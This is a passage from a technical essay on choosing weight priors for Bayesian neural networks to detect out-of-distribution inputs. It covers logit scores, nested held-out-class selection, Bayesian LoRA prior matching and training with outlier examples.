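Raina and Schmah worked with much less data and kept a fifth of their images for validation. For MNIST, they multiplied the KL term by 0.1, so each image counted about ten times. Besides entropy and mutual information, they compared three scores based on logits, the raw class scores before the softmax. For the BNN, they averaged the logits over the posterior samples.

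- The maximum logit is the highest class score. A low value suggests an OOD input.
- The neighbour distance is the distance from an image's logits to those of its fifth nearest training image (tenth for CIFAR-10).
- The class-aware distance adds the distance to the nearest class and subtracts the average distance to the other classes.

The table gives AUROCs averaged over four OOD datasets, with the ordinary network first and the BNN second.

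| Score | MNIST, 500 images | MNIST, 5,000 images | CIFAR-10, 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.47, 0.86 | 0.79, 0.96 | 0.90, 0.91 |
| Maximum logit | 0.41, 0.89 | 0.76, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.93 |
| Neighbour distance | 0.86, 0.85 | 0.92, 0.92 | 0.82, 0.81 |
| Class-aware distance | 0.85, 0.90 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.90, 0.91 |

The BNN's large advantage on MNIST depends on the score used to detect unfamiliar images. With the neighbour distance, the ordinary network did as well as the BNN, so its logits contained information about unfamiliar images that its entropy did not reflect. On CIFAR-10, where both networks started from pretrained weights, the difference was at most 0.02 with any score.

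The study did not compare priors on the same data, so the BNN's advantage could come from the prior, from averaging or from other differences in training.

There is also a problem with crediting the mixture prior for the good performance of mutual information on MNIST, because the training objective did not use the mixture exactly. The KL divergence from a mixture has no simple formula, so Raina and Schmah replaced it with an upper bound, the weighted average of the divergences from the two components. The components have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5 and weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Apart from a constant, this average equals the divergence from a single normal with precision (one divided by the variance)

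$$\frac{0.75}{0.1^2} + \frac{0.25}{0.5^2} = 76,$$

or a standard deviation of 0.115. The network therefore trained as if it had an ordinary, fairly narrow normal prior, and the heavier tails of the mixture cannot explain the results.

### Data size, approximation or test?

A small calculation can distinguish three possible reasons why a prior seems not to matter. It uses the earlier linear model with two weights, where the data determine the sum of the weights well but give no information about their difference. The table gives the variance of the prediction for three prior standard deviations, with $\beta = 1$.

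| Prior standard deviation | Exact, familiar input (1, 1) | Exact, unfamiliar input (1, −1) | Independent normals, either input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.02 | 0.018 |
| 1 | 0.095 | 2 | 0.182 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 200 | 0.200 |

Widening the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 10 multiplies the exact variance at the unfamiliar input by 100, but it raises the variational approximation's variance there by only 10%. The approximation has to use the same variance in both directions, so the familiar data keep it narrow even at the unfamiliar input, which removes most of the prior's effect.

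Real networks may have the same problem. *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) notes that variational BNNs are often overconfident on OOD inputs, and attributes this to the variational approximation rather than to Bayesian inference itself. Fortuin and colleagues also suspected that the approximation hid differences between priors.

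Raising $\beta$ does not fix the approximation in this example. With a prior standard deviation of 1 and $\beta = 10$, the variational variance rises from 0.182 to 1 at both inputs. A fixed limit on the variance might now reject the unfamiliar input, but it would also reject the familiar one, and the AUROC stays at 0.5. In a nonlinear network, a larger $\beta$ could increase disagreement more on unfamiliar inputs, as Toure and Stephens expect. Testing this would require varying $\beta$ while holding the rank and the prior fixed.

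The choice of test inputs can also hide the prior's effect. At the familiar input, even the exact variance changes by only 5% when the prior standard deviation rises from 1 to 10. Butter and colleagues measured uncertainty on a grid covering the same square as the training data, so their test could not have detected a large effect elsewhere. They also had plenty of data and, like most variational studies, used a normal distribution for each weight. Any of these three choices could explain why the prior appeared to have little effect. Repeating their experiment with a few hundred examples, test points outside the square and HMC as a reference would show how much each contributed.

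## Choosing a prior for a particular dataset

No single prior did best in every experiment, so a designer has to choose one for the data at hand. The main methods for doing this optimise different things:

| Method | What it optimises | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Validation on known classes | Accuracy or NLL on held-out inputs from the training classes | Trained networks and labelled validation data |
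| Validation on left-out classes | False positive rate on classes left out of training | Several trained networks for each prior |
| Marginal likelihood | Probability of the training labels, averaged over the prior | Usually a trained network, but no validation data |
| Prior predictive matching | Agreement between the spread of predictions under the prior and the spread in the data | Training data only, before training starts |

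Validation on known classes is a poor guide to OOD detection, as the mismatch of rankings in the 2020 experiment suggested, though it suits a classifier that will receive inputs only from those classes. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, found a similar mismatch when comparing two convolutional architectures. ResNet networks classified images more accurately than VGG networks, but a confidence threshold detected OOD images better with VGG.

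As an example of using the marginal likelihood to choose a prior variance, suppose 100 weights share a normal prior with mean zero and unknown variance $\sigma^2$, and each weight's estimate from the data alone has a standard error of 0.5. Averaged over the prior, each estimate has a variance of $\sigma^2 + 0.25$. If the average squared estimate is 1.25, the marginal likelihood is highest at $\sigma^2 = 1$.

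Prior predictive matching gives the same answer here, because it sets the predicted average square, $\sigma^2 + 0.25$, equal to the observed 1.25. In a neural network the answers can differ, because the marginal likelihood is usually approximated around trained weights. A prior predictive check can reveal a bad scale, but unlike matching, it does not calculate a better one.

Neither method accounts for unseen classes. In the sine-wave example, the periodic prior had the higher marginal likelihood even though its uncertainty did not rise outside the data. Only validation on left-out classes measures detection directly, but just for the kinds of unfamiliar input the designer thought to leave out. A prior that works well for detecting unseen digits may work badly for detecting photographs of clothes.

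### A nested procedure for ten classes

Choosing a prior on left-out classes and reporting the result on the same classes would make the prior look better than it is. A nested procedure uses separate classes for the two steps. For a dataset with ten classes, such as MNIST, it could work as follows, starting from a random division of the classes into five pairs:

1. Set one pair aside as the outer unseen classes, and do not look at its images until step 5.
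2. Leave out each of the other four pairs in turn as the inner unseen classes. Train a network on the remaining six classes under every candidate prior.
3. For each network, find the confidence threshold at which the true positive rate is 80% on held-out images of known classes. Record the false positive rate on the inner unseen classes at this threshold.
4. Average the false positive rates over the four inner pairs, and choose the prior with the lowest average.
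5. Train a network with this prior on all eight classes, and another with a default normal prior. Set their thresholds in the same way and measure their false positive rates on the outer pair.
6. Repeat the procedure with each of the other pairs as the outer pair.

Fixing the true positive rate prevents a prior from scoring better just because it makes the network less confident on all inputs. The target rate has to be below the accuracy of every network, since an incorrect prediction does not count as a true positive.

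The candidate priors should also have the same variance. For a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the uniform prior needs bounds of $\pm 1.73\sigma$ and the Laplace prior a scale of $0.71\sigma$. A Student-t prior with three degrees of freedom needs a scale of $0.58\sigma$, and a Cauchy prior truncated at five times its scale needs a scale of $0.62\sigma$. Testing each shape at several values of $\sigma$ would show whether shape still matters once every prior has a suitable width.

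Each network from step 2 can be used twice. For example, a network trained without the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3 can be used both when 0 and 1 are the outer pair and when 2 and 3 are. Four candidate priors therefore require 40 inner networks and at most ten outer ones, and 12 candidates require at most 130 networks in total.

The five rounds may choose different priors. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* notes that nested cross-validation averages error rates obtained with different settings. The outer result therefore measures how well the selection procedure works rather than any one prior. To choose the final prior, the designer repeats the inner steps with all ten classes, leaving out each pair once, and then trains on all the data.

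The interval for the result should reflect the variation between classes. Suppose that switching from the default prior to the chosen one changes the false positive rate by −2.0, −0.5, −1.5, +0.5 and −1.0 percentage points on the five outer pairs. The mean change is −0.9, with a 95% t-interval from −2.1 to +0.3, so the benefit is uncertain. Testing more images of the same digits would barely narrow this interval if most of the variation comes from the choice of digits. The interval is approximate because the five training sets overlap. Ten classes allow 45 pairs, so repeating the procedure with other pairings would give a less variable average.

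### How reusing the classes flatters the winner

Suppose four priors all have a true false positive rate of 10%, and each measured rate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The lowest of the four measured rates will average 7.9%. With 12 equally good priors, the lowest will average 6.7%. When the prior with the lowest measured rate is tested on new classes, its rate will average 10% again.

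Testing every prior on the same classes reduces this bias, because a difficult class raises all the rates together. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the winning prior's rate averages 9.0% with four priors and 8.4% with 12.

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, demonstrated the problem on simulated datasets of 40 samples, half from each class. All 6,000 features had the same distribution in both classes, so no classifier could do better than a 50% error rate on new data. They used cross-validation to choose a classifier's settings and recorded the cross-validation error of the best ones. This error was below 30% on 18.5% of the datasets for one type of classifier and on 38% for another, a support vector machine. Repeating the whole selection inside an outer cross-validation loop removed nearly all of the bias.

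The 2020 experiment gives a rough estimate of how much choosing a prior for each dataset could help. Picking the prior with the fewest false positives on each of the four datasets would have given an average false positive rate of 5.6%, compared with 6.3% for the Laplace prior on all four. This small gain is optimistic, because the same unseen classes are used both to pick the prior and to measure its rate. Silvestro and Andermann did not test how well a prior chosen this way would do on other unseen classes.

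Shafaei and colleagues showed that a detector can overfit badly to one set of OOD images. They trained a classifier to separate familiar images from images in a second dataset, which it did nearly perfectly. On OOD images from a third dataset, its average accuracy was 68%, where guessing would give 50%. Methods with more freedom to adapt to the second dataset generally overfitted most. Choosing one prior from a short list allows much less overfitting than training millions of weights, but in both cases the best defence is to test on unfamiliar inputs that were not used to choose the prior or train the weights.

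### Low-rank fine-tuning of language models

Training dozens of large models is impractical. In *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026) instead estimate the scale of the prior before fine-tuning.

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a cheap way to fine-tune a pretrained network. It freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + \Delta W, \qquad \Delta W = UV$$

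The matrix $U$ has $K$ columns and $V$ has $K$ rows, where $K$ is the rank of the correction. For a 1,024 by 1,024 weight matrix, a full correction would have about a million trainable values, while a correction of rank 8 has 16,384.

The Bayesian version puts an independent $N(0, \sigma^2)$ prior on every entry of $U$ and $V$. This prior is centred on the pretrained network because the correction is zero when both matrices are zero. Its scale $\sigma$ represents how far fine-tuning is likely to move the network.

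Each entry of the correction is a sum of $K$ products:

$$\Delta W_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} U_{ik}V_{kj}$$

Each product has a variance of $\sigma^2 \times \sigma^2 = \sigma^4$. The products are independent, so their variances add up to

$$\theta = K\sigma^4.$$

A rank of 4 with $\sigma = 0.1$ and a rank of 64 with $\sigma = 0.05$ both give $\theta = 0.0004$. Doubling $\sigma$ at a fixed rank multiplies the variance by 16.

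For small corrections, the network's output changes approximately linearly with $\Delta W$. If $g(x)$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the adapted weights, the variance of the output under the prior is about $\theta\,\lVert g(x)\rVert^2$. The rank and the scale therefore affect this variance only through $\theta$. The rank $K$ also affects the tails, since each entry of $\Delta W$ has kurtosis $3 + 6/K$, which is 3.75 for a rank of 8.

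### Estimating the scale from two classes

Let $p_n$ be the pretrained network's probability of the positive class for example $n$, and let $y_n$ be the true label, 0 or 1. The residual is $r_n = y_n - p_n$. We can learn little about $\theta$ from a single residual, because even when 0.6 is the correct probability, the residual is either 0.4 or −0.6.

Pairs of examples are more informative. The same unknown correction affects every example, so it makes their residuals correlated, while the randomness in each label is independent. For two different examples,

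$$\mathbb{E}[r_n r_m] \approx \theta\,\langle g_n, g_m\rangle,$$

where the inner product $\langle g_n, g_m\rangle$ measures how similarly a change in the weights affects the two outputs. Fitting $\theta$ to all pairs by least squares gives

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_{n\ne m} r_n r_m \langle g_n, g_m\rangle}{\sum_{n\ne m} \langle g_n, g_m\rangle^2}.$$

For example, suppose three texts have pretrained probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.4, labels of 1, 1 and 0, and gradients of (2, 0), (2, 1) and (−1, 1). Their residuals are 0.4, 0.3 and −0.4.

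| Pair | Product of residuals | Inner product of gradients | The two multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.12 | 4 | 0.48 |
| 1 and 3 | −0.16 | −2 | 0.32 |
| 2 and 3 | −0.12 | −1 | 0.12 |

The last column adds up to 0.92 and the squared inner products add up to 21, so $\hat\theta = 0.044$. In all three pairs, the residuals are related in the way a shared correction would produce. If the third label were 1 instead of 0, the estimate would be −0.009. A variance cannot be negative, so in that case Kuśmierczyk and colleagues use the narrowest prior they allow, which keeps the network close to its pretrained state.

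Three examples are far too few in practice. In simulated classification tasks with 400,000 examples each, the average estimate of $\sigma$ was within 6% of the true value. The linear approximation also fails when the prior allows large changes. It was accurate while the average prior variance of the output was below about 0.003, a standard deviation of about five percentage points if the output is a probability. Above that, the formula overestimates how much the output varies, so the method chooses too narrow a prior.

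Rearranging the sums makes the computation grow with the number of examples instead of the number of pairs. For RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, the estimate took at most 40 seconds, while fine-tuning took 30 to 40 minutes.

### Precision and rank

LoRA software usually multiplies $UV$ by $\alpha/r$, where $r$ is the rank and $\alpha$ is a constant. This changes the variance of each entry to $\theta = \alpha^2\sigma^4/r$. Expressed as a precision, $\lambda = 1/\sigma^2$, the prior that matches an estimate of $\theta$ is

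$$\hat\lambda = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\hat\theta\, r}}.$$

The precision is therefore inversely proportional to the square root of the rank, and one estimate of $\theta$ gives a prior for every rank.

Kuśmierczyk and colleagues compared this rule with the precision that gave the lowest validation NLL. The table shows their results with 1,024 examples from AG News, a dataset of news articles on four topics.

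| Rank | Estimated precision | Best precision on validation data | Test NLL, estimated | Test NLL, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3,340 | 2,512 | 0.367 | 0.308 |
| 16 | 1,670 | 631 | 0.411 | 0.301 |
| 64 | 835 | 158 | 0.486 | 0.300 |

The best precision $\lambda$ fell about fourfold each time the rank $r$ quadrupled, so it was proportional to $1/r$ rather than the $1/\sqrt{r}$ given by the rule. The rule keeps the variance of the predictions constant under the prior, where $U$ and $V$ are centred on zero and the variance is proportional to $1/(r\lambda^2)$. After training, $U$ and $V$ are centred on non-zero values, and the experiment used a linear approximation around those values. Under that approximation the variance is proportional to $1/(r\lambda)$, so keeping it constant requires a precision proportional to $1/r$.

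The square-root rule is therefore correct for the prior, but with this approximation it makes the posterior too narrow at high ranks. Temperature scaling on validation data corrected the loss, bringing the NLL to between 0.300 and 0.305 at every rank, but it gives up the advantage of not needing validation data.

### Results on RoBERTa-large

The main experiment used AG News and three datasets of positive and negative reviews: SST-2, MR and CR. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues fine-tuned the LoRA weights without a prior and then fitted a Laplace approximation around them. The methods below share these weights and differ only in the precision of the prior, except that the single fitted network has no posterior.

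For OOD detection, the inputs were news articles for the review classifiers and film reviews for the news classifier, with mutual information as the uncertainty score. The table gives averages of the published results over the four tasks. Each cell lists the values for 64, 1,024 and 4,096 examples. (CR has only 3,012 examples in total.)

| Method | NLL | ECE | OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single fitted network | 0.81, 0.65, 0.47 | 0.09, 0.07, 0.06 | – |
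| Marginal likelihood | 0.81, 0.61, 0.28 | 0.31, 0.33, 0.12 | 0.55, 0.74, 0.82 |
| Prior predictive matching | 0.40, 0.29, 0.24 | 0.04, 0.04, 0.03 | 0.81, 0.83, 0.82 |
| Validation search | 0.36, 0.23, 0.21 | 0.06, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.80, 0.82, 0.82 |

Prior predictive matching had a much better NLL than the single network, and a better NLL than marginal likelihood in all 35 runs with up to 1,024 examples. Validation search had a better NLL than matching. It set aside a fifth of the examples to choose the precision. The other methods also trained without those examples, so the comparison doesn't measure how much matching could benefit from training on the full dataset. With 64 examples, only 13 of which were used for validation, matching had a better average ECE than validation search.

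Validation search chose the precision with the lowest NLL on known classes, which was again not quite the best precision for detection. On the three review tasks, matching had a higher AUROC than validation search in 30 of 34 runs, although the average differences were at most 0.03. On AG News, validation search was ahead by 0.01 to 0.02. Marginal likelihood had the highest AUROC on AG News with 4,096 examples, 0.95, but did worse than chance with 64.

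These tests are easier than detecting an unseen class. A news article differs from a film review in vocabulary and subject, but an article on a fifth news topic would resemble articles on the other four. The study did not leave any classes out of training, so it does not show which prior would best detect a new topic.

### Training under the estimated prior

The poor results for marginal likelihood came partly from how the networks were trained. For trained weights $w$ with $d$ entries, the Laplace approximation to the log marginal likelihood is, apart from constants,

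$$\log p(D \mid w) - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\log\det(\Lambda + \lambda I) - d\log\lambda + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2\bigr),$$

where the matrix $\Lambda$ describes how sharply the data constrain the weights. The formula assumes that $w$ is the posterior mode under the prior with precision $\lambda$. Training without a prior breaks this assumption. It can leave the weights too large, and the last term then favours a low precision, or a wide prior. Marginal likelihood did choose precisions orders of magnitude lower than matching did, which made the predictions far too uncertain. On AG News with 64 examples, accuracy fell to 40%, compared with 86% for the other methods.

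In an appendix, Kuśmierczyk and colleagues also used the estimated prior during fine-tuning, by adding $\frac{\hat\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the training loss. The ECE of the single network and of marginal likelihood fell sharply, and all the methods reached a similar NLL. Marginal likelihood now gave a precision close to $\hat\lambda$, and with little data it detected OOD inputs better than matching. The penalty reduced accuracy on the smallest training sets, where it kept the network too close to its pretrained state, but made little difference with about 1,000 examples or more.

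Based on the appendix, a practitioner can set the prior by matching before training, then refine it using marginal likelihood, which requires no validation data. The appendix also suggests that using a sensible prior during training matters more than the choice among these methods afterwards.

### Training for low confidence on unfamiliar data

A designer can train a network to be uncertain about unfamiliar inputs instead of looking for a prior that happens to make it uncertain. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2021) argue in *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks* that BNNs had lagged behind other OOD detectors because those detectors, unlike BNNs, were trained on OOD examples.

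Researchers tested four ways to include out-of-distribution images in training. The simplest adds a "none" class to the network and labels all these images with it. The other three keep the original classes and train the network to give them equal probabilities on these images.

The OOD training images were small photographs from ImageNet, a large and varied collection. The test used six other OOD datasets for each task. The table gives the percentage of OOD images that the network accepted when its threshold accepted 95% of familiar images, so lower is better. Outlier exposure trains a single non-Bayesian network to make low-confidence predictions on the same ImageNet photographs.

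| Method | MNIST | FashionMNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNN, Laplace approximation | 19.4 | 68.7 | 17.1 | 53.6 | 81.3 |
| Same BNN with a "none" class | 6.6 | 8.3 | 1.5 | 20.1 | 47.4 |
| Deep ensemble | 10.6 | 61.4 | 10.1 | 32.3 | 73.3 |
| Outlier exposure | 5.4 | 16.2 | 2.1 | 22.8 | 54.0 |

The "none" class reduced false positives by about two thirds or more on every dataset except CIFAR-100. It changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, and it improved ECE on every dataset except SVHN. But its effect on calibration depended on the type of BNN. With a stochastic-gradient sampler on CIFAR-10, the "none" class reduced false positives from 60.3% to 25.0% but raised ECE from 1.7% to 6.2%.

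Shafaei and colleagues doubted that a finite set of examples could represent everything that belongs in a "none" class. The ImageNet results partly address this doubt, because the test datasets were not used in training. Even blurred and scrambled versions of the training images helped, reducing false positives on CIFAR-10 to 26.4%. But ImageNet is an obvious source of unfamiliar objects for a photo classifier, and Kristiadi and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear where to find suitable examples for specialised problems such as medical analysis.

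Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, adds a penalty for confidence on unlabelled OOD inputs to the objective of a variational BNN. For each such input $x$, the penalty is

$$-\sum_{y} \log p(y \mid x, w),$$

averaged over the variational distribution. It is smallest when all classes have equal probability. With two classes, it is 1.39 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 and 4.62 for 0.99 and 0.01. A second penalty reduces calibration error on known classes.

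In tests with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the calibration penalty alone cut the BNN's ECE by about half but did not help it detect OOD images. The confidence penalty greatly improved detection, but a heavier penalty lowered accuracy on known classes. Huang then added a selector that withholds predictions when the network's confidence is predicted to be unreliable. With both penalties and the selector, the BNN had better accuracy, calibration and detection than a version without the calibration penalty, but only when the selector rejected more than half of the familiar images.

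Huang's OOD images for training and testing both came from TinyImageNet, so detection may be worse on other kinds of unfamiliar images.

Training on OOD examples doesn't change the weight prior, so a designer can combine this training with any of the priors above. The examples specify which inputs should get uncertain predictions, information that no choice among normal, Laplace and Cauchy priors can provide.

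### The objection from Bayesian principle

A prior should describe beliefs held before seeing the data. Using the same data to choose the prior and then update it counts the evidence twice, which may make the posterior too confident. Kristiadi and colleagues describe data-dependent priors as controversial and add that such a prior would make the KL term in variational inference hard to compute, so they treat their OOD examples as data instead. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues object to choosing a prior based on the outcome of fine-tuning, but their own method also uses the training labels, although it runs before training.

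The reply from empirical Bayes, the practice of estimating a prior from the data, is that this approximates a fully Bayesian calculation. A designer who is unsure of the scale $\sigma$ can give it a prior of its own and average over it:

$$p(w \mid D) = \int p(w \mid D, \sigma)\,p(\sigma \mid D)\,d\sigma$$

If the data determine $\sigma$ precisely, $p(\sigma \mid D)$ is narrow, and using the single best value gives almost the same posterior.

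This works better when more weights share the scale. In the example with 100 weights, the estimated prior variance of 1 has a standard error of about 0.18. Raising or lowering it by that amount changes the shrinkage of each estimate from 20% to 18% or 23%, so using the data twice does little harm. With only one weight, estimated at 0.4 with a standard error of 0.5, the marginal likelihood is highest at a prior variance of zero. The posterior would then put all its probability on a weight of zero, based on one noisy estimate. Averaging over $\sigma$ would avoid this error.

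LoRA falls between these cases. It has hundreds of thousands of trainable weights, but we can observe only their combined effect on the labels. In the simulated tasks, the estimate of $\sigma$ typically varied by 11 to 17% between tasks with the same true prior. On AG News, one of the three random training samples gave a much smaller $\hat\theta$ and a noticeably worse NLL than the other two. A designer with little data could therefore average over several plausible scales instead of relying on one estimate.

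Choosing a prior using left-out classes treats the prior as a setting of the detector, like the confidence threshold. This needs a different defence from choosing the prior that makes the training data most probable. The prior no longer represents anyone's beliefs, and the posterior loses some of its usual interpretation. The evidence for such a prior is its false positive rate on the outer classes, which were not used to choose it.
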